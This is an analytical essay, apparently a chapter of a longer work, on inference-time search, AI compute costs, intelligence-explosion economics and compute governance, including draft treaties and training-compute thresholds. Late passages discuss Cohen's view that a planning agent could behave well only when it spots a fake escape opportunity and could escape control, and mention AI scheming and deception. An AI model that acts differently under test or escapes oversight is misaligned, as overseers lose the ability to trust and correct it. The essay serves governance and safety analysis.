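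A developer who knows that a model will make many attempts at each problem should also train it differently. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between training and attempts. A model with *N* parameters takes about 6*ND* calculations to train on *D* tokens and 2*N* to produce each token, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same amount of computation. One pass through a model with 70 billion parameters takes as much computation as 70 passes through a model with 1 billion. If the small model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 70 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%.

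That calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard. If the small model has a 2% chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 1%, but 70 attempts solve only 38% of all the problems, and further attempts can never solve more than half. Roberts and colleagues therefore modelled the spread of difficulty as well as the average.

They fitted their formulas to 106 small models and eight tasks. They found that repeated attempts favour much smaller models trained on far more text than the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained some models this way and confirmed that these models did better. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Because a success meant that any one of the attempts was right, the gains are available only to someone who can recognise the right answer. Repeated sampling had the same limitation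 in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

### What more inference compute buys

The returns to search usually follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. In the o1 chart, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from 20% to 80%. The odds of a right answer rose sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1, so each factor of ten in compute multiplied the odds by four. If this continued, the next factor of ten would raise the score from 80% to about 94%, and the one after that to about 98%. A model starting at 1% would reach only about 4% with its first factor of ten.

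Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) looked at what this means in dollars. He used a METR chart showing how, as spending rises, agents complete longer software tasks at a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so Ord could divide the agent's cost by that time to get an hourly rate and compare it with the engineer's rate of about $120.

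Each agent had a task length at which its hourly rate was lowest, which Ord called its sweet spot. These lowest rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond the sweet spot, the hourly rate rose quickly. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost roughly 25 times as much, about $240 instead of $10. On its longest tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time.

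Ord warned that the OpenAI prices were partly estimates and might be several times too high. He also had curves for only a few models, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The shape of the curves matters more here than the prices. An agent that needs one long, difficult plan to succeed has to work on the expensive part of the curve.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduces a newer and harder test, made up of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI agent must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. The agent generates many possible proofs and checks them with Lean, an evaluator that almost never makes mistakes. The language model decides what to try and can delegate work to copies of itself, rather than having an outside program run a tree search.

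Five models each attempted every problem once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The others, including OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, used up their budgets without solving any. At a fixed budget, success therefore depended on using a better model.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, bringing the total to five.

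| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each.

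These figures don't give a proper scaling curve, because Epoch AI changed the budget, the agent's set-up and the number of attempts all at the same time, and didn't try every problem equally often. Every success on the three additional problems cost at least $300, so the larger budgets mattered. Luck mattered too, because Astra failed some of its attempts at each one.

The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems together cost $1,586, less than 1% of the total. Most of the rest was spent on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. A predictor that could identify in advance which problems Astra could solve would have saved more than any likely improvement in the proof search itself, by ruling out problems in the same way that a good predictor prunes branches of a search tree.

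Some of the money also paid for translation into Lean. An OpenAI model's proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version also had to formalize an earlier result missing from the Lean library. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore warns that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

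They designed the benchmark partly because AI companies announce their successes without saying how many problems they tried or what they spent, leaving "a numerator without a denominator". According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. So AI could do much more in 2026 than it did at $300 a problem. But this count, too, leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it can't show how much further search would go with more money.

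### Cheaper at a fixed level, dearer at the top

The cost of a given ability falls quickly after a model first achieves it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast, using benchmark results and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of what it had been. Better algorithms, cheaper hardware and competition all contributed.

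Other estimates put the fall in price as high as 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures partly because they priced a completed test instead of a single token. Reasoning models can cost less per token but more per answer because they write more tokens. The rate also varied with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

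Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and strongest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that this extra reasoning explains most of the recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues found partial support for this. Higher spending was associated with about half the improvement on GPQA Diamond, but with much less of the improvement on the mathematics and programming tests.

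Ord saw rising inference costs as a lasting burden, since developers pay for training once but users pay for inference every time. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any particular task falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

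Suppose a search that produces a useful plan costs $50,000. If costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year, the same plan costs $5,000 to $10,000 after one year and $500 to $2,000 after two. Meanwhile, the cost of being the first to reach a new capability can keep rising.

### Who makes and runs the hardware

Only a few companies supply the hardware that the largest AI companies need. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Google designs its own. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that the chips use.

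Search is especially demanding on memory. A computer has to hold the model's parameters and a record of the text on each branch it's exploring, so a wide search can run short of memory before it runs short of processing power. In late 2025, AI data centres were buying so much memory that manufacturers of ordinary computers faced shortages and sharply higher prices.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres and their equipment. The largest AI sites now need around a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Suppose each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, and one copy of a model runs on eight chips. A gigawatt then powers 500,000 chips, enough for 62,500 copies. In the same time, the site's owner could search about three steps further ahead than someone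 with a single eight-chip server if the search keeps 30 options at each step, or ten steps further if it keeps 3.

Money can't remove all the delays in building more hardware. A chip factory often takes three years or longer from groundbreaking to full production. A data centre may take a year or two, and a new grid connection can take longer. Elon Musk's xAI got its first site in Memphis running in about four months in 2024 by using an existing factory building, but it brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. A system trying to expand quickly would therefore have to rent, buy or steal existing chips.

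Companies can spread search over many places, whereas training requires one enormous site. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they sit close together, but separate branches of a search need much less communication. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord therefore expects that developers will have less need for power-intensive data centres if they rely more on inference after release. The total amount of computing may still grow.

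### Who could put one together?

Only about five companies can clearly train a general model at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Several Chinese companies are close behind. Many more organisations can build a search around another developer's model. Epoch AI has published the code for its Erdős agent, and a university department could afford the $20,000 that the benchmark run cost. The department would depend on the model's developer, which can refuse a request or close an account.

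That control disappears when a company publishes a model's weights. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the frontier by a few months to a year. In November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and middle prices on GPQA Diamond were already open, while the most accurate were closed. Smaller models can lag further in practice than on tests. Epoch AI notes that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere, and that models below a certain size may be unable to have strong general abilities as agents.

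If a model needs a long search to do something dangerous, a small group with a copy of the weights still has to pay for that search. Ord therefore thinks that heavier use of inference would make open weights somewhat less important. Falling prices may bring a dangerous plan within the group's reach in a year or two if the plan only requires a fixed level of ability. But if it has to get past defenders who use the newest models and far more hardware, the group may stay behind even as its own system improves.

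## Could software improvements replace hardware growth?

A developer that can't get more chips can still write better software for the ones it has. When people do this work, the pace depends on how many good researchers the developer can hire. If AI systems did it, software that ran twice as efficiently would let the same chips run twice as many of these systems, which could look for the next improvement. This feedback loop might keep AI improving quickly even if nobody built another data centre.

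In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether automating AI research could produce years of progress in months or less. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate their own research. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, language models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could in principle run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The figure also assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models, and it leaves no compute for customers. Even so, it is far above the thousands of researchers that the leading companies now employ.

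### Why progress might fade or accelerate

Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so even a huge research staff doesn't guarantee faster progress. Returns to research effort are measured by *r*, the number of times software quality doubles, over the long run, each time research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and every doubling of software quality doubles their number. If *r* is 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder problems, and each doubling of quality takes as long as the last. If *r* is below 1, the problems get harder faster than the staff grows, so each doubling takes longer.

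Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

*A* is software quality and *E* is research effort. A higher λ means extra effort brings more progress, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. If *E* grows in proportion to *A*, each doubling of *A* takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table uses a β of 1 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

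| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 11 days | 17 months |

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, as Chan and colleagues report. Averaging λ and β across the subfields gives an *r* of about 1.4. If *r* stayed at that value and nothing else interfered, AI would be progressing at ten times today's pace after about a year and a half, and the software would be roughly 360 times better.

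The estimates are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each subfield, which misses contributions from neighbouring subfields. Their data also come from years when the supply of chips was growing fast. Some of the progress they credit to software may have come from the extra hardware, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

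Other omissions could make the true value higher. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. The calculation also treats a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

The equation can't hold for long in any case, because with an *r* of 1.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 19 months. Economists have checked such equations against industries that grow by a few percent a year. Physical limits must also eventually push *r* below 1. A large training run can last three months or more, which is already longer than the third doubling in the bottom row of the table. To keep up, AI researchers would have to shorten the runs or keep improving a model they had already trained.

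### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers would need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. If the number of chips stays fixed, a growing number of researchers has to share the same capacity for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. Butter and margarine are substitutes because a cook who runs out of one can use more of the other. Left and right shoes are complements because making more left shoes is useless without right shoes to match.

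Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use about σ% more compute per researcher. Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose research effort depends equally on compute *K* and researchers *L*:

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

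The next table keeps *K* at 1 and shows how much research effort a larger staff provides. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*).

| Researchers, as a multiple of today's | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If researchers and compute are complements, even a million times more researchers can't quite double the effort in this example. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that software alone could then cause explosive progress only if each advance made the next so much easier that human researchers could set off the explosion by themselves. They consider that fairly implausible. If researchers and compute are substitutes, the condition is the usual one, that *r* must exceed 1.

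Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought as chips became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Each of their 27 observations covers one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database and pay from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. They used the cost of renting chips as the price of compute.

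They analysed these figures with two models. The raw-compute model counts all research compute alike and gave a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. The frontier-experiments model counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, and it gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for goods that are useful only together, such as a left and a right shoe.

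The two economic models give different results because the compute needed for the largest AI models grew faster than its price fell. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest model needs 100 times as much, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, companies shifted a growing share of their research budgets from pay to compute. In the raw-compute model, compute had become cheaper, so the shift is what buyers do with substitutes, whereas in the frontier-experiments model, experiments had become more expensive, so the shift is what buyers do when they can't manage without something.

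I don't put much weight on either number. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The number of full-size experiments a company could run therefore never changed in their data, which especially undermines the frontier-experiments estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio was constant, but nobody has shown that it was. The raw-compute estimate is fragile too, because σ fell to 0.89, just on the complements side, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

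The dispute depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full size. If an experiment at a thousandth of the size is informative enough, a company can run 1,000 times as many. AI researchers who were good at extrapolating from small tests could get around much of the chip shortage. More efficient software alone wouldn't have this effect, because a company would use it to train a stronger model, and a full-size experiment would still take up the same share of its chips.

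### Improvements that only work at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that some software improvements save a lot of compute in large training runs but very little in small ones. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's group found that software made the initial training of language models 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to a nearly hundredfold gain for the largest developers and a less than eightfold gain for developers of small models.

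Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which a model's capability is $\min(A,T) \times T$, where *A* is software quality and *T* is training compute. If *A* is 50 and *T* is 100, capability is 5,000. Doubling *A* raises capability to 10,000, but doubling it again adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. AI researchers could therefore invent excellent software that nobody had enough chips to use.

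The record might also reflect what developers were looking for. They expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that work best in small training runs. They might find plenty of these methods if the supply of chips stopped growing. University groups already do some of this work because they can't afford large runs. A hardware slowdown could redirect software research as well as hold it back, and we can't tell from past data how much progress the new direction would bring.

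### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI systems already help enough with research to make progress accelerate without more people or chips. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the feedback loop between better AI and faster research to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

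Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even four times is very likely an overestimate. They add that speeding up people's tasks speeds up research as a whole by less, because experiments use up much of the budget.

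The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If only that figure changed, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably can't sustain itself yet but is getting stronger.

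An experiment by METR gives some direct evidence of diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns on their work fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are little evidence of how much progress better agents would make.

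AI research may also speed up only where a program can check the results. Agents could get very good at making code faster without getting much better at managing a company or judging which scientific problems matter. A search would then need less compute, but its predictor might still be inaccurate about events in the wider world.

Companies also earn money from better software and spend it on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in their theory but leave it out of their estimate, because factories and data centres take longer to build than software does to improve. Software has therefore tended to add to hardware growth so far, and nobody has tested whether software could keep improving at the same pace without that growth.

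### What physical limits would stop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates how fast AI is improving from whether that improvement is self-sustaining. He measures the second with a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. The effects of a gain grow from one system to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Suppose a small gain in AI's research ability could raise research productivity by 6%, only half of that boost survives testing and reaches the next system, and the gain makes further progress 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 3%/2% = 1.5, so the effects of the gain grow.

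In this model, a company that doubles its budget makes faster progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. It also can't speed up the growth of those effects indefinitely. If the number is 1.5 and each new system takes six months, the effects can grow by at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times a year, however many researchers there are. The growth can also stop as ideas become harder to find, unless somebody discovers a new approach.

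In Burtsev's model, hardware limits what developers can run. In one scenario, software progress alone would take about 12 years to get from general AI to superintelligence, but superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as general AI, and the supply grows by only about 28% a year. If developers start with eight times the compute that general AI needs, hardware grows fast enough to avoid any delay. If they start with twice as much, they have to wait nearly 16 years for the remaining 50-fold increase, which delays superintelligence by about four years. If the compute supply didn't grow at all, they could design superintelligence but never run it.

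Burtsev chose these numbers to show how the model behaves, not as forecasts. Growth of 28% a year is far slower than the recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a 50-fold increase would take a little over three years. Hardware would delay the software in this scenario only if construction slowed sharply.

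### Superintelligence on a gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's cost module, argued in 2025 that the attention to data centres may be misplaced. He doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence however far developers scale them, but he expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's. He thinks AI that matched a person in ability and speed would need only something like a single gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using to train language models in 2022.

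Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome and has hardly changed since people lived on the savannah. Yet it has let people invent farming, computers and rockets without anyone preparing training data for each new skill. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple, very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. A system that used it would learn mostly by working things out, as AlphaZero did, so most of the difficulty would be in getting it to work at all. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research might make it superintelligent within two years at most, without it needing to improve itself.

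If software efficiency tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a thousandfold gain would take a little over six years, so the size of the gain isn't outlandish. Byrnes's scenario is unusual because the gain arrives with a sudden leap in ability and almost nobody expects it.

One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, or more than 3,000 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. This is a serious problem for running the AI on a single card if it needs what each connection stores, but nobody knows how much of the brain's detail an AI would have to copy. Another reader pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about equally well, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that those designs may share a limitation because they share the same general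 approach, and Byrnes is predicting a different one.

Others doubted that anyone would find such an algorithm soon, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding it. One reader argued that people expect superintelligence very soon only because language models have done so well. Byrnes answers that some valuable ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, stay undiscovered for decades even though they look simple afterwards. That shows a late discovery is possible but gives no reason to expect one within any particular period.

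Even if Byrnes is badly wrong about the gaming card, training could still be cheap. One reader estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. A small company could pay for one such run, but probably not for all the failed attempts, since a thousand of them at the 2025 price would cost $200 million.

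Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, rather than become researchers. GPT-6 Astra's proofs of open Erdős problems and the research that companies now credit to their models are evidence against that prediction. But this evidence doesn't show that his more efficient algorithm is impossible, and language models might help somebody find it.

### Two kinds of better software

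Some software improvements have the same effect as buying chips. If all of the 360-fold gain in Chan and colleagues' calculation reduced the compute needed for inference, a search that keeps 3 options at each step could look about five steps further ahead on the same hardware. Its evaluator would still score options the same way. Such an improvement barely weakens Pressman's argument, because the machine gets stronger without needing to value intelligence. It also helps most when there is already a large stock of chips. The 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would all run on hardware already available to OpenAI.

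Byrnes's algorithm would be a different kind of improvement. If he is right, the danger depends much less on hardware, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method became known. But Pressman's argument is weakest for a design that, like Byrnes's, wins by learning efficiently from experience. Byrnes lists stronger intellectual curiosity among the ways it could surpass people, so it might value learning for its own sake, as Land thought an advanced mind would. That wouldn't make it safe, and Byrnes expects it to be more prone to scheming and deception than language models.

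## Would limits on hardware reduce the risk?

Pressman's paperclip maximiser can exist only if somebody supplies its chips, so people could prevent it by withholding them. Governments already restrict some sales of AI chips and apply extra rules to models that took a lot of compute to train. How much these limits would reduce the risk depends on whether they cover search as well as training, and on how fast better software makes up for missing chips.

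### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. A large AI project needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, but nobody can take back a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and calculate their computing power. Because few companies make the most advanced chips, a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of suppliers.

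They rated the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on these four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Researchers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

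A trained model is much harder to track than the chips used to train it. People can run a copy on fairly little hardware, post its weights online or steal them, so a government that waited until after training to act would have to find every copy. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules that apply both before and after training. They point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

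Governments could keep an international register of chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or require several parties to approve a risky run. They could also limit the connections between chips so that nobody could combine them into one large training cluster. This would do little to restrict search, because chips can explore separate branches with little communication between them.

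Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance works less well for small deployments, especially of models with published weights. It could still show who has the most inference hardware, which matters more if a system gets its strength from search.

### Existing thresholds and a draft treaty

Most existing rules apply above a certain amount of training compute, measured in individual calculations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) gives the example of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* rule, its training took 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion calculations, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act but below the one in California's SB 53.

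Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the strictest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote a complete draft treaty.

| Measure | Applies to | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ calculations | The law presumes a systemic risk and gives the developer extra duties | In force |
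| US Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10²⁶ | Developers had to report to the government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ | Large developers publish their safety framework, and developers report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| US chip export controls | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, depending on the buyer's country | Sellers need a licence or can't sell | In force since October 2022, with several changes |
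| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ | A ban, with monitoring from 10²² | Proposal |

The European and Californian laws don't cap training, so a developer can exceed the threshold by any amount if it carries out the duties that then apply. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

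Export controls affect who gets the chips more than how many exist. If Nvidia can't sell a chip to a company in China, it can usually sell it to one in Texas. The controls may slow down Chinese developers without reducing the largest search anyone could run.

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and approves and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low. Two well-known models from 2025 are already above it, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train new ones above the limit.

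Outside monitored data centres, nobody could keep more chips together than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, together they would take about two weeks to do 10²² calculations and four years to do 10²⁴. Somebody with a legal unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model but would need years to break the ban.

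To enforce the halt, the coalition would have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would then have continuous access to the chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to monitor them. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for this and propose building up to it in stages.

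### Limits on planners

A threshold based on training compute treats a plain predictor and a planner alike if both took the same number of calculations to train. Michael Cohen, who devised the box-and-camera thought experiment with Hutter and Osborne, wants the law to single out planners.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that governments shouldn't let developers build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They define such an agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period (Center for AI Policy interview with Cohen).

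A predictor combined with a search fits this definition well if it looks far ahead. The search produces the plans, the predictor predicts their results, and the evaluator supplies the goal. The definition covers any goal, whether making paperclips or improving human welfare. Cohen agrees that some long-term planners would be wonderful to have, but says nobody knows how to build one that would stay under human control even if it could escape.

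He doesn't think tests can settle whether a particular system is safe. Giving it a real chance to escape would be reckless, and if it recognises a fake chance, it has a reason to behave. Hundreds of successful tests on systems that couldn't tell a real chance from a fake one wouldn't show whether the first system that could was safe. The clip-maker presents a similar problem, since its behaviour reveals nothing for eight periods out of ten.

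Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. However well such a system predicts human writing, its plans will be about as good as people's. In the September 2024 interview, he described chatbots as a hybrid whose strength came from imitation, with some rather weak reinforcement learning added. OpenAI announced o1 six days later, and reinforcement learning has since become much more important, so the exemption would cover fewer of today's models.

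The exemption also creates a loophole, because a company could legally train a plain predictor and somebody else could then add a search. A law based only on the compute used in training would not cover this. Cohen stated the rule more broadly to the Center for AI Policy. His version would stop people from *running* any planning algorithm, including search, with so much compute that nobody could rule out its escape.

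He was much less definite about the amount. He thought a safe limit might be 10 to the power of twenty-something or perhaps thirty-something, and he accepted that any workable limit would also restrict some harmless systems. Planners that don't look far ahead would remain legal. Cohen has designed one that works with a person in a sealed room and receives reward only for what happens before the door opens, so it gains nothing by planning for the world outside.

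### Search escapes a training threshold

A developer can train a model just below a legal threshold and make up the difference with search. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this helps. If the model uses *m* times the usual inference compute, then

$$\text{effective training compute} = \text{actual training compute} \times m^{0.7}$$

The table applies the rule to a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations, the most that the draft treaty allows.

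| Increase in inference compute | Performs like a model trained with |
|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ |
| 100 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 720 times | 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 times | 6 × 10²⁶ |

With 100 times more inference compute, the model would perform like one well above the European threshold. The exponent is uncertain, and some estimates for language models would make the loophole larger.

The rule also assumes that a system can use the extra compute. Ord notes that many ways of scaling up inference reach a plateau, after which more compute makes no difference. Companies have quickly raised the amount of compute at which this happens, and OpenAI ran its o3 model with 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. The loophole is largest for problems with a reliable evaluator, such as Lean or a count of paperclips.

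The main answer to Ord's objection is that search needs chips too, so a cap on chips restricts it even though a cap on training doesn't. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, a company can do only 1% as many tasks with the same hardware. The gigawatt site described earlier could run 62,500 copies of a model, while the 16 chips allowed by the treaty could run two. A search that takes an hour at the gigawatt site would take about three and a half years on 16 chips.

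This works only outside the monitored data centres. Inside them, the draft treaty lets companies run existing models, and the inspectors' first job is to tell training from inference. A huge search for a crude goal is inference, so the treaty would allow it. Scher and colleagues recognise that controls on inference would have to be more intrusive, and say governments would need them once an existing model could cause a catastrophe or do a substantial part of AI research. Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown so much since they wrote that in November 2025 that the second condition may already be close to being met.

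Limiting inference directly is difficult. Osogami points out that it's often unclear what counts as one run, because a system can store its results for another to use later. Separate users can also run the same search without knowing about one another. If 100 users each run it once, and each run has a 1% chance of finding a plan that exploits a dangerous loophole, the chance that at least one of them finds such a plan is about 63%, even though no single user has done anything unusual. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, but Ansari notes that this is easier for a few customers with long training jobs than for many small, automated requests.

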